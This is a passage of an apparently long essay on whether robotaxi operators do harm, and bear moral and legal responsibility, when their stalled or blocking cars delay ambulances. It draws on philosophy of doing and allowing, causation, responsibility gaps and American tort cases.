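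| | Foot | Quinn | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns in front of ambulance | Allowing if it enables, doing if it sustains | Doing, on a plain reading | Doing if the help belonged to the patient |
| Car stalls where it stood | Probably allowing | Probably allowing | Doing if the help belonged to the patient |
| Brake does not engage | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Monitor stays silent | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |

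### Whose help was it?

The patient does not own the ambulance, but the city sent it for that patient, and the operator has no claim on it. Several philosophers think such claims determine whether blocking aid does harm or only allows it. Jeff McMahan imagines someone jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. An enemy takes the net away, and the person dies. The enemy kills that person, whereas a donor who cancels a payment that would have saved lives in a poor village merely allows people to die.

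McMahan argues that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the protection either needs that person's continuing support or has not yet begun to work. An ambulance on its way has not yet begun to work, but the operator did not send it, so blocking it is doing harm by McMahan's test.

Samuel Rickless disagrees. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would merely allow the first person to die. A robotaxi company bears the patient no malice either, but the example helps it less than it seems to, because the passer-by is saving five people and a car stuck in front of an ambulance is saving nobody at that moment.

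Others put such cases in a category of their own. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is worse than merely allowing harm when the victim needs resources that do not belong to the agent. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and even more to avoid doing it. In their experiments with Matthew Lindauer, people treated removing a barrier as a separate category.

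This middle position fits the blocked ambulance best, at least when the car drives into its path, because the patient had help coming from someone else and the company had no right to stop it. However, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral judgement of conduct affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing, so anger at robotaxi companies may make a blocked ambulance look more like a killing.

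### Can a car cause a death without touching anyone?

The robotaxi blocks an ambulance that would have prevented the patient's death, without exerting any force on the patient. Philosophers call this pattern double prevention and disagree about whether it is causation. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes two relations that the word "cause" covers. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and one event produces another if it helps to bring it about. The patient's death depends on the stopped car but is produced by the illness.

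Hall's best-known example is a wartime bombing raid. A fighter pilot called Newt would have shot down the bomber, but his plane malfunctions and explodes before he gets the order, and the bomber destroys its target. The destruction depends on the malfunction, yet it seems odd to call the malfunction a cause of it.

Jonathan Schaffer's gun example suggests that double prevention can be causation. In many guns, a spring is ready to drive the striker into the cartridge, and a small catch holds it back. The trigger only moves the catch out of the way. If double prevention were never causation, pulling the trigger would not cause the gun to fire. Schaffer's *Disconnection and Responsibility* (2012) argues that absences can be causes, and that denying this creates a serious problem for the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Moore needs a separate basis for responsibility in cases of negligence, where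 the fault is often a failure to do something.

Ordinary speech supports Schaffer's view. *The metaphysics of causal models* points out that theories requiring a physical process between cause and effect struggle to account for natural sentences such as "The driver's failure to brake caused the accident". But Helen Beebee denies that omissions are causes. She argues that if a gardener's failure to water the plants caused them to die, then so did the same failure by everyone else who could have watered them. She thinks an omission can help to explain a death without being one of its causes. Sarah McGrath replies that omissions can be causes when something that ought to have happened did not. The gardener was supposed to water the plants and the monitor was supposed to sound, while passers-by had no such job.

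Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, offers a rule that fits both Newt and the gun. Double prevention is causation if it interrupts something that is already holding the harm back, as the catch was holding back the spring, but not if it stops something that has not yet begun to hold it back, as with Newt, however far along that thing is. Skow discusses a true story in which a Judge Tally countermanded a telegram that would have warned a man that killers were coming. The telegram was well on its way, but nothing had yet held the killers back, so on Skow's view the judge did not cause the death.

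An ambulance that has not reached its patient is like the telegram. By Skow's rule, the robotaxi that blocks it does not cause the death, however close the ambulance was. Even in Sammy Davis's case, where paramedics were already caring for the patient, a blocked road would have delayed only the surgery, which had not begun.

Skow thinks this also makes a moral difference. He compares someone who shoves away a pillar that is holding up another with someone who stops a boulder that would have rolled in front of a victim and shielded them. The shove seems worse. But nobody sent the boulder to protect the victim, whereas a dispatcher did send the ambulance, so the comparison leaves out the fact that matters most to McMahan and Hanser. Skow doesn't put much weight on the moral argument either. The company can be responsible for a death that depends on a stopped car even if it is wrong to say that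 the car caused the death.

### The best argument on each side

The best argument that the robotaxi does harm is that the ambulance would have got through if the robotaxi had never been on the road. The brake and the monitor are different, because without them the pedestrian and the heart patient would have died anyway. Kamm makes a similar point that someone who is allowed to die loses only life that they would have had with the agent's help. The patient in the ambulance case needed only room for the ambulance to pass, not help from the robotaxi company.

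Comparing what happened with a world without the agent is not a reliable way to define doing harm. Shelly Kagan imagines a prince who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, but the king still only allows him to die. The comparison can also miss harm. If another car would have filled the same gap in a traffic jam, the robotaxi made no difference, yet it was still the vehicle in the way. The comparison works for the ambulance, apparently because the operator does not own the road, whereas the king was entitled to keep his own food.

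The best argument that the company only allows the death is that the illness kills the patient, and the company would have to act to prevent the death, by answering a call or sending someone to move the car. Woollard argues that without the freedom to allow harm, our bodies and belongings would be at other people's disposal. Also, if a car that arrived lawfully and then stalled does harm, so does every van in a queue that an ambulance later needs to pass. Using a road at all would then need the sort of justification that killing needs.

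This argument is persuasive for the stalled car but weak for the car that turns into an ambulance's path. Even for the stalled car, it overlooks the fact that the company put the car there. Philosophers have discussed a related case in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn her victim in the afternoon. Nathan Hanna argues that she must warn the victim even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. She has a stronger duty than a bystander because she created the danger. A robotaxi company has done nothing wrong by sending out a car, so its duty is presumably weaker than the poisoner's, but the company is not a bystander either.

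### The legal duty not to impede a rescue

Common-law courts draw a similar distinction between misfeasance, which is harmful action, and nonfeasance, which is a failure to act for someone's benefit. People generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. Section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, applies this rule no matter how grave the danger or how easy the rescue. Its commentary describes older decisions under which a man may sit on a dock, smoke his cigar and watch another drown.

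Under Section 326, however, a person who intentionally prevents a third person from giving necessary aid is liable for the resulting physical harm. Section 327 extends this to negligence, where the defendant "knows or has reason to know" that someone is giving aid or is ready to give it.

The California Court of Appeal extended this idea to the refusal of a telephone call in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983). In August 1977, a man in Happy Jack's Saloon was threatening Darrell Soldano. A customer crossed the road to the Circle Inn and asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the telephone. The bartender allegedly refused both requests, and the man shot Soldano dead. The court accepted that the inn had no special relationship with Soldano and that nobody had to go to his aid. It still held that the bartender had a duty to make the call or allow it, because the danger was plain and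 letting the customer use the telephone would not have burdened the inn. The court limited the duty to telephones in the public part of a business during opening hours, and only where someone had clearly conveyed an imminent danger. It sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the inn was liable.

Other courts have applied the same principle to more active interference. In *Riggs v. Colis* (1985), a man drew a knife on someone moving to help a stabbing victim. The Idaho Court of Appeals held that a claim needs a victim, a rescuer and a person who interferes, and that the interference must actually have prevented the aid. A jury had to decide why the man had drawn his knife. In *Barnes v. Dungan* (1999), the complaint alleged that the defendants had stopped a co-worker from giving CPR. New York's Appellate Division noted that no court in the state had directly faced the issue.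 In a criminal case, *Commonwealth v. Marcelli*, the judges found that a man had acted wantonly and recklessly when he physically stopped a dying man's girlfriend from getting medical help.

PATLA, a Pennsylvania trial lawyers' association, quotes a further rule in an article on the duty of care. Under this rule, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if that conduct was blameless. This is close to the moral point about the teapot. It would stop the operator of a stalled car from arguing that it had no duty to move the car merely because the breakdown was nobody's fault.

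### Trains in the way of fire engines

The nearest precedents for a robotaxi in front of an ambulance are more than ninety years old and involve trains. In January 1870, firefighters in Somerville, Massachusetts, laid a hose across a railway line to reach a burning factory and began to bring the fire under control. The crew of a freight train had enough warning to stop but drove over the hose and cut it, and the factory burned. In *Metallic Compression Casting Co. v. Fitchburg Railroad*, the railway argued that it owed the factory nothing and that the fire had done the damage. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court replied that the railway might have no "active duty" to the factory but had a "negative duty" not to interfere unlawfully, and sent the case to trial.

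The Illinois Supreme Court went further in *Houren v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Co* (1908), because the train was not moving. At 2.10 one morning, fire engines reached a Chicago street blocked by freight cars with no locomotive. The railway took about half an hour to clear a gap, and meanwhile the fire spread to Thomas Houren's cottage. Illinois law forbade trains to block a public road for more than ten minutes, so the court treated the blockage as negligence without further proof. It held that the blockage and the fire together caused the loss, and upheld a judgment for $600. Houren did not have to prove with certainty that the firefighters would have saved the cottage.

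The railway also argued that two policemen at the crossing could have uncoupled the cars and let them roll clear. The court called this "entirely too far-fetched" and said it was not the police's job to keep the cars off the street. A robotaxi operator might well make a similar argument, since officers can sometimes drive its vehicles away.

A railway could also be liable for a moving train. In Syracuse in 1912, a slow freight train 2,160 feet long cut off two hose carts on their way to a factory fire. Its crew knew about the fire, could have stopped within 40 feet, and could have opened a gap in two minutes by uncoupling the train. They kept going, and the delay lasted 15 minutes. The New York Court of Appeals (1919) restored the jury's verdict for the factory because a railway in a public street is entitled only to a fair use of its tracks.

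The case most like a stalled robotaxi came before the California Court of Appeal (1928). A freight train of 44 cars lost steam pressure in Oakland in September 1923 and stopped across two streets. The engineer took the engine away for repair and left the cars there for an hour and three-quarters. Employees telephoned the company, but nobody tried to move the train until the company learned that a shipyard behind it was on fire. Firefighters climbed through the train and fought the fire with the shipyard's own inadequate hoses until their equipment arrived, half an hour late. The jury found for the railway, but the trial judge ordered a new trial and the appeal court agreed. It held that an unexplained blockage of a street crossing by a train is enough evidence of negligence. The main complaint was that the company had left the train across the streets for far too long, rather than that it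 had broken down.

Courts did not always hold railways liable for blocking firefighters. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Scruggs & Echols* (1909), a train had stopped at its usual place to wait for clearance and happened to stand between a hydrant and a burning building. The crew did not move it when firefighters asked. The majority of the Supreme Court of Alabama found no liability. They reasoned that running over a hose would have been an "active" use of the railway's property, whereas leaving a train where it already stood was "merely passive". Justice McClellan dissented, calling the crew's indifference "little short of shocking". He compared the railway to a man who refuses to unlock a gate so that firefighters can reach his neighbour's house, and pointed out that the obstacle was a machine built to move.

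This Alabama decision is the best precedent for an operator whose car stalls, but it rests on the railway's right to ordinary use of its own track. A robotaxi stands on a public street, like the trains in Chicago and Oakland. Operators may do better with an Arkansas ruling on a street railway that had torn up a road to repair its track, which kept fire engines from reaching a burning shop. The company was not liable because it had worked with care and did not have to plan for extraordinary emergencies. A court could take the same view of a robotaxi that stops briefly for a good reason.

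Parked trains still delay emergency crews. Firehouse's *Parked Train Delayed Firefighters to Elmo, TX, House Fire* (2024) reports that one held up firefighters for 13 minutes, although their station was a quarter of a mile from the fire.

### Where the moral and legal lines part

Skow's distinction gives different results in these railway cases. The hose in Somerville was already holding back the fire, so the train that cut it caused the loss. The fire engines in Chicago had not begun to fight the fire, so by Skow's rule the parked cars did not cause the loss of the cottage. Neither court gave this difference any weight. The Massachusetts court said that practical distinctions matter in law "rather than those which are merely theoretical", and the Illinois court cited a similar hydrant case as indistinguishable from its own. An operator is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing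 that the ambulance had not yet reached the patient.

Courts can also impose liability for conduct that philosophers would usually call allowing. Under McMahan's test, the bartender's refusal at the Circle Inn would probably count as a failure to help, since the telephone belonged to the inn. The court still found a duty, because helping would have been so easy. In Alabama the railway owed nothing, even though moving the train would also have been easy and the crew's refusal was morally about as bad as the bartender's.

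The brake and the monitor show the same mismatch between philosophy and law. Under all three philosophical accounts, both cases count as allowing harm, but a company that undertakes to help can acquire a legal duty to do so. Courts applying product law also consider whether the design was defective. On that basis, a Florida jury in 2025 held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

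Someone can do harm in the moral sense without being careless or knowing that anyone is in danger, but section 327 applies only to a defendant who knew, or had reason to know, that a rescue was under way. In the December 2025 blackout, the ambulance bound for Natoma Street had already set out when city staff first called Waymo's hotline about the car in its way. Waymo could argue that no one at the company knew of the ambulance before that call. The patient's lawyer could answer that the cars are built to detect sirens, and a court would have to decide whether the company had reason to know what its car's sensors registered.

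## Who can be morally blamed when no one chose the outcome?

A company can do harm by blocking an ambulance even if nobody who works there deserves blame for it. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. Andreas Matthias puts these conditions strictly in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. Most accounts add that ignorance doesn't excuse people who should have found out.

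The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 shows how these conditions apply. Engineers had written the rule that a car at a dark traffic signal may ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait. They could have written a different rule, such as one that sent the car to the kerb after a minute without an answer. The rule worked well as long as answers came quickly, so the engineers were careless only if they should have foreseen that many cars would ask at once. They probably should have, since power cuts are common and about ten Cruise cars had stalled together in North Beach in 2023. An engineer who worked only on the cameras had no reason to think about that risk.

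Managers had more control, because they set the ratio of agents to cars and decided when to suspend the service. They suspended it almost an hour after the surge in requests began. Whether that delay was careless depends on what they could see during that hour and whether an earlier suspension would have freed any cars.

The remote agents on shift could answer only so many requests, so they had almost no control over the queue. But an agent who gives a wrong answer makes a choice about a particular vehicle, as one apparently did by telling a Waymo in Austin that it could pass a school bus.

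Regulators control whether the vehicles run. California's agencies could have asked for proof that a fleet would cope with a power cut. But Texas law gives cities no say over the vehicles, so it would be unfair to blame Austin's officials for the Waymo that got in an ambulance's way there. Since NHTSA's letter to developers in July 2026, neither operators nor regulators can claim they didn't know about the general problem.

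Several people may therefore each be slightly at fault for taking a risk too lightly, although nobody chose to hold up the ambulance near Natoma Street.

### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

Matthias argues that machines that learn create a new problem, which he calls the responsibility gap. In his view, if an ordinary machine works as its operating manual describes, the user is responsible for the results because they could predict what it would do. If it departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict or control it well enough to deserve blame.

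Matthias describes a lift that, like a stopped robotaxi, causes trouble by staying where it is. The lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower, and it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a business meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias also describes programmers who design a system for detecting lung cancer to err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. He thinks nobody can justly blame them for the false alarms if they made the system's limits clear. Robotaxi developers made a similar trade when they accepted unnecessary stops to avoid collisions. But the patients who get false alarms are also the ones the test protects, whereas a stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance carrying a patient who never chose to use the robotaxi.

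Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raises the same problem for autonomous weapons. He argues that if such a weapon commits an atrocity, the designers are not to blame, because they built it to make its own decisions. The commanding officer, who did not choose the target, is not to blame either, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for its deaths, and concludes that using these weapons is unethical. That requirement is specific to war. Societies allow many activities, such as surgery, in which people sometimes die through nobody's fault, so his conclusion does not apply to robotaxis.

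Matthias's argument also fits the blackout badly. People wrote the dark-signal rule and understood it, and Bloomberg reported afterwards that Waymo would update the software across its fleet. Matthias says that programmers are responsible for errors they can find and fix. The responsibility gap he describes is more plausible where a trained neural network misreads a scene in a way no test had revealed, such as classifying an ambulance as parked when it is about to leave, though even then somebody decided how much testing was enough for a public road.

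### An old problem of organisations

Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the result and whether that person acted willingly and knowingly. He rejected the habit of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

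His method of looking at each person in turn suits robotaxi companies. A chief executive may never have heard of the dark-signal rule, and if only "Waymo" is blamed, nobody inside the company learns what they should have done differently. But the method may produce only a list of minor faults, which can seem a poor response to a death.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to scale back or halt AI and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as demanding explanations and imposing sanctions, that people can adapt to new machines. His account is persuasive for explanations and sanctions but less so for blame, because people have to deserve blame.

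In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci criticised attempts to dismiss the gap as a false problem, along with attempts to treat it as intractable or to fix it with a single law or technical tool. They distinguished four gaps:

- A culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame.
- A moral accountability gap, where the people involved cannot explain what the system did.
- A public accountability gap, where officials cannot give citizens such an explanation.
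- An active responsibility gap, where nobody beforehand sees it as their job to prevent the harm.

After the blackout, San Francisco's officials could not tell residents how long the disabled cars had blocked the streets, because Waymo would not tell them. Closing the active gap matters most for future patients, because someone whose job is to ask what the whole fleet will do in a power cut may prevent the next blockage.

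Herman Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into two. One part is the difficulty of knowing who is responsible, and the other is "control misalignments", in which control is not where it ought to be. The second describes the blackout well, because knowledge and control, the two conditions for blame, were in different organisations. City dispatchers knew which ambulance was stuck but could not move the car, while the people who could move it did not know about the ambulance. The hotline that should have connected them kept dispatchers on hold.

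John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), even welcomes some responsibility gaps, because machines can spare people the burden of tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important. This argument may apply to a car that has to choose in an instant between two collisions. But a company that employs too few remote agents is making an ordinary decision about costs, not a tragic choice, since it could hire more.

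### Does a tiny risk matter?

Even a careless person might argue that the carelessness hardly mattered, since on the middle estimates for Waymo's fleet, only about one obstruction in 1,450 causes a death.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of tiny contributions to a large harm. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly turns up the current for a thousand victims. Together they cause severe pain, but none makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that no torturer acts wrongly. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987), Shrader-Frechette raised the same question about the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, which killed and sickened people and allegedly did many others harm too slight to notice.

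Parfit at first thought we might have to explain the wrong by what the torturers do together. In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft from 1988, he changed his mind and appealed only to the effects of each single act. He imagined a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday, when the machines are already half primed, and presses the button once. Whether other torturers or a flash of lightning had primed the machines makes no difference to the victims, so Parfit thought it made no moral difference either. By the same reasoning, an operator whose car adds five minutes to an ambulance's journey cannot excuse those minutes by pointing out that a burning substation had already slowed the traffic.

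Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, looks for the chance that a single act matters. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. A shopper who buys one chicken will probably change nothing, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. If n people act in the same way, and their acts together do an amount of good g and an amount of harm B, the expected value of each act is

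g/n − B/n

which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total good. Kagan thinks the torturers are a case of the same kind. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and agony when all are on. The reports must change somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a difference that the victim can feel.

Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, disagrees with Kagan, arguing that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference, so its expected harm would be zero. Mattias Gunnemyr raises a different objection to Kagan's argument, that a threshold may exist without being perceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold does no morally relevant harm.

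These objections are serious for the torturers but much weaker for a fleet, because death is not a matter of imperceptible degrees. Each time-critical patient whom a car delays has some added chance of dying, whatever happens to the others. Kagan mentions this simpler case in a footnote. The expected harm here is the number of delays multiplied by the added risk from each.

Nefsky's doubts are more relevant to the queue for remote help. Richard Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses her point, taken from Mark Budolfson, that someone who knows about a supply chain's buffers may be confident that one purchase is far from any threshold. On an ordinary day remote agents presumably have time to spare, so one more car delays nobody. During a blackout every extra car can lengthen the queue. An operator that looked only at ordinary days could add a thousand cars,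 one at a time, and conclude that each was harmless. But the operator sets the number of cars and agents, so unlike a shopper it can work out roughly when the queue will overflow.

When the company makes a decision for its whole fleet, it is like a single person turning all thousand torturers' switches at once, which nobody would call harmless. Only its employees can argue, as one torturer among the thousand might, that their own part was tiny. Nefsky's view in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) may answer them. She thinks a person's act can play a significant part in bringing about a result even if the result does not depend on it. On that view, an engineer who says nothing about a dangerous rule may share some responsibility, even if the managers would have ignored a warning.

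### Why the company can see a total

At the middle estimate of 500 obstructions a year across 3,000 cars, the average car blocks an emergency vehicle about once every six years. Any one of these events looks like bad luck to a firefighter or a remote agent.

The total is much steadier. If the obstructions are independent, their number typically varies from year to year by about the square root of the average, which here is 22. The operator could expect between about 455 and 545 in 19 years out of 20. Deaths are rarer and so less regular. With an average of 0.35 a year, the chance of at least one death in t years is

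1 − e^(−0.35t)

which is about 30 per cent for one year and 97 per cent for ten. A fleet ten times as large, with the same rates, would have a 97 per cent chance of contributing to a death every year.

Obstructions are not independent, because a power cut or a lost connection can stop many cars in the same hour. This makes the yearly total less regular but not unforeseeable, since an operator can be sure there will be more power cuts without knowing when. The rates are also very uncertain, though less so for the company, which has its own records.

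Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge does not help to assign responsibility. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he writes, that does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no error. He is right about a particular death, which no manager could have foreseen. But managers who decide on the size of a fleet or the number of remote agents are choosing between total numbers of deaths, and statistics are the knowledge they need for that choice. They can deserve blame for accepting too high a total even if they could not have foreseen any particular death.

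It also follows that the blame need not depend on whether anyone dies. Parfit's draft compares the Causal View, on which people who do more harm deserve more blame, with the Kantian View, which he prefers and on which blame depends only on what people intended and tried to do. His example is someone running upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath. Parfit thinks that luck cannot make the carelessness worse, though it is natural to think that this person doesn't yet know how badly they have acted. If he is right, managers who employ too few agents are as blameworthy in a year without a death as in a year with one.

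### Do the lives saved cancel the lives lost?

On present evidence, Waymo's cars probably prevent more deaths than they contribute to. An operator could argue that it owes nothing for the deaths its cars contribute to because they prevent more.

An essay on the website of Stanford CIS (2013), a centre for internet law and policy, uses round numbers to show why this is troubling. If autonomous cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, they might do so by saving 20,000 people while being implicated in 4,000 new deaths. Most of those 4,000 would have lived if the cars had never existed, and the benefit would have gone to other people.

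A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will say that a fleet that saves more people than it kills should stay on the road, but that does not excuse every death the fleet causes. As Kagan explains the theory, an act is wrong if acting differently would have had better results. The operator could run the same fleet with more remote agents or with a better rule for leaving the lane. The cars would avoid the same crashes either way, so avoiding them cannot justify the worse option. That benefit matters only if the improvement would cost so much that the operator had to run fewer cars and leave more of the driving to people.

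In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross argues that whether an act counts as harmful depends on the alternative people compare it with. On this view, an operator who compares its fleet with human drivers and a fire chief who compares it with a fleet that keeps out of the way can both be right about whether the fleet does harm.

An operator may have chosen well even if someone dies. Parfit imagines ten miners trapped together as the water rises, equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and another gate does the reverse. A third gate saves nine wherever they are. A rescuer should close the third gate, because guessing between the other two would save only five on average, even though one miner is then certain to die and a lucky guess would have saved all ten. A cautious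 stopping rule may be like the third gate, if the operator has honestly looked for a better rule.

On a rights-based view, the patient's claim is not weakened by other people's good fortune. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) criticises rules that only minimise harm, because they cannot take account of Philippa Foot's distinction between the negative right not to be harmed and the positive right to help, or of the different claims that people have in an emergency. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients and then carelessly kills one cannot excuse the death by pointing to the others. How far this applies to an operator depends on whether its car has done harm or only allowed it.

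The operator's best reply is that, judged before anyone falls ill, the fleet makes nearly everyone safer, so nearly everyone has reason to accept it. Brian Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) that companies should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce the total. The two aims could conflict here. A housebound woman of 85 with heart disease gains little from safer streets and may need an ambulance several times a year, so she could be worse off with the fleet even if the city as a whole is better off.

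### What someone can owe without being to blame

Accepting the fleet does not settle what its operator owes a patient the fleet has delayed. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, given the danger, but should still pay for the furniture. Likewise, an operator could be right to run its fleet and still owe compensation to people the fleet harms.

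A company may also owe an answer to the people its system has harmed. Kiener (2025) discusses the Lorry Driver Paradox, three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true. Bernard Williams's well-known lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame him, but we would think something was wrong if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener's solution is strict moral answerability, a duty to respond to the people one has harmed even without having been at fault. An apology without the full facts, like the one Waymo gave San Francisco's supervisors, meets only part of such a duty.

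Some philosophers think people can volunteer for responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A robotaxi executive could make a similar promise. But accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy, and the promise might protect colleagues who were careless. Kiener thinks that people can instead make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened, much as a promise creates a duty. This model seems better for a company, because it can promise explanations and records more credibly than guilt.

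Who should pay for the loss is a separate question from who is to blame. In Matthias's example of a rover that falls into a hole on Mars in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society pays through taxes or insurance. That seems fair for a public space mission but less fair for a company that sells rides and keeps the fares, although the public also benefits if its cars crash less often.

A duty to compensate also requires that the obstruction actually harmed someone, which blame does not require, at least on Parfit's view. Judging by the marathon figures, after a delay of a few minutes nobody could usually say whether the obstruction had harmed a particular patient who died.

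## Can a court find that the stopped vehicle caused a particular death?

Suppose a woman of 74 has a heart attack, a stalled robotaxi holds up her ambulance for four to five minutes, and she dies in hospital nine days later. Her family sues the operator for wrongful death. Even if they can prove that the operator had a duty to keep its car out of the ambulance's way and was careless about it, they would still have to prove that the carelessness caused her death.

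### The but-for test

Courts first apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's negligence. The comparison assumes that robotaxis were still operating in the city but that the defendant was careful. If a careful operator would have needed two minutes to move the car, only the delay beyond two minutes counts against the defendant, which could easily halve the delay that the family can blame on negligence.

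Nobody can observe what would have happened if the vehicle had moved, so courts rely on probability. In civil cases the family must meet the more-likely-than-not standard, which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, describes as "a more than 50% probability" that the wrongful conduct caused the harm. A family recovers all its damages if it shows a probability of 51 per cent and nothing if it shows 49 per cent.

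If the family knows only that a delay of this length came before her death, its best evidence is the marathon study, which implies that the delay caused 3 of the 28 deaths among every 100 delayed patients. The probability that the delay caused her death is then about 11 per cent, so the claim fails.

### Doubling of risk

American judges developed this way of reasoning in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals. Many families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Such defects also occur without the drug, and no doctor could tell by examining a child whether Bendectin had caused the defect. The families had to rely on epidemiology, which compares how often an illness occurs in people with and without an exposure.

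Suppose a defect affects 10 in 10,000 children whose mothers did not take a drug and 15 in 10,000 whose mothers did. Five of the 15 cases are extra, so the chance that the drug caused any one of them is a third. The chance passes one half only if the drug more than doubles the risk, to over 20 in 10,000. In general,

probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The Texas Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in a Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), though it declined to make doubling a rigid test.

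The formula is another way of writing the attributable share. For the heart patients, RR is 28/25, or 1.12, which gives the same 11 per cent. To win on statistics alone, the family would have to show that the delay raised the risk of death from 25 per cent to more than 50 per cent. At the upper limit of the marathon study's confidence interval, the risk is only about 31 per cent.

The doubling rule can be too strict when a court knows more than the statistics. In *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (2023), Simons, a law professor at UC Irvine, discusses an example by Elissa Gentry. If each 1 per cent of extra speed adds 2 per cent to the chance of a crash, a driver doing 90 miles per hour in a 70 zone has not doubled the risk, which would take a speed of 105. Yet most jurors would readily blame the speed. Simons agrees that they should be free to blame it, and suggests that a speeding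 driver who crashes was probably careless in some other way too.

The marathon figures may also understate the effect because they count deaths within 30 days. A patient who dies on the ninth day instead of the twentieth does not add to the total. Courts generally treat hastening a death as causing it, but the damages would then cover only the lost days.

### Substantial factor and proximate cause

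The paramedics who treated Sammy Davis wrote that the delay had "contributed to" a poor outcome. Many courts similarly ask whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Despite its looser wording, this test is usually no easier to meet than the but-for test. Under California's standard jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Texas requires families to meet both tests.

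The 2025 Texas decision in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake* shows how hard the additional test can be to meet. In December 2014 a pickup lost control on an icy interstate, slid across a 42-foot median and hit an oncoming lorry about two seconds later. A seven-year-old boy died and his sister was paralysed. Experts on both sides indicated that the vehicles would not have collided if the lorry had been going 15 miles per hour instead of about 50, and a jury awarded the family almost $90 million. Chief Justice Blacklock accepted that the lorry's speed might be a but-for cause but reversed the judgment. In his view the lorry had only furnished the condition that made the injuries possible, and its presence was a "happenstance of place and time".

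A robotaxi operator sued in Austin would surely cite this case and argue that the heart attack killed the patient while its car merely happened to be in the road. That argument is strong if the car stops seconds before the ambulance arrives, but much weaker if it stays there for minutes with a siren behind it, because the court stressed that the lorry driver had no time to react. Blacklock also limited the decision to assigning responsibility between two colliding drivers, and noted that part of the responsibility could fall on other conduct that made the injuries worse.

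Texas courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Together these tests make up proximate cause, which limits liability to causes that are closely enough connected to the harm. After NHTSA's letter of July 2026, operators can hardly claim that they could not have foreseen a blocked ambulance.

### The bus, the police car and the crowd

A robotaxi operator would also blame whatever else contributed to the death. An intervening cause is something that happens after the defendant's negligence and may break its connection with the harm. The bus hit Davis before the delay, so the collision was not an intervening cause. A death can have several proximate causes, so the bus operator and the robotaxi operator could both be liable for Davis's death. American courts usually hold whoever injured a person liable for mishaps in the rescue and treatment too. Davis's family might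 therefore have recovered the whole loss from the bus operator, if its driver was at fault, without proving that the robotaxis made any difference.

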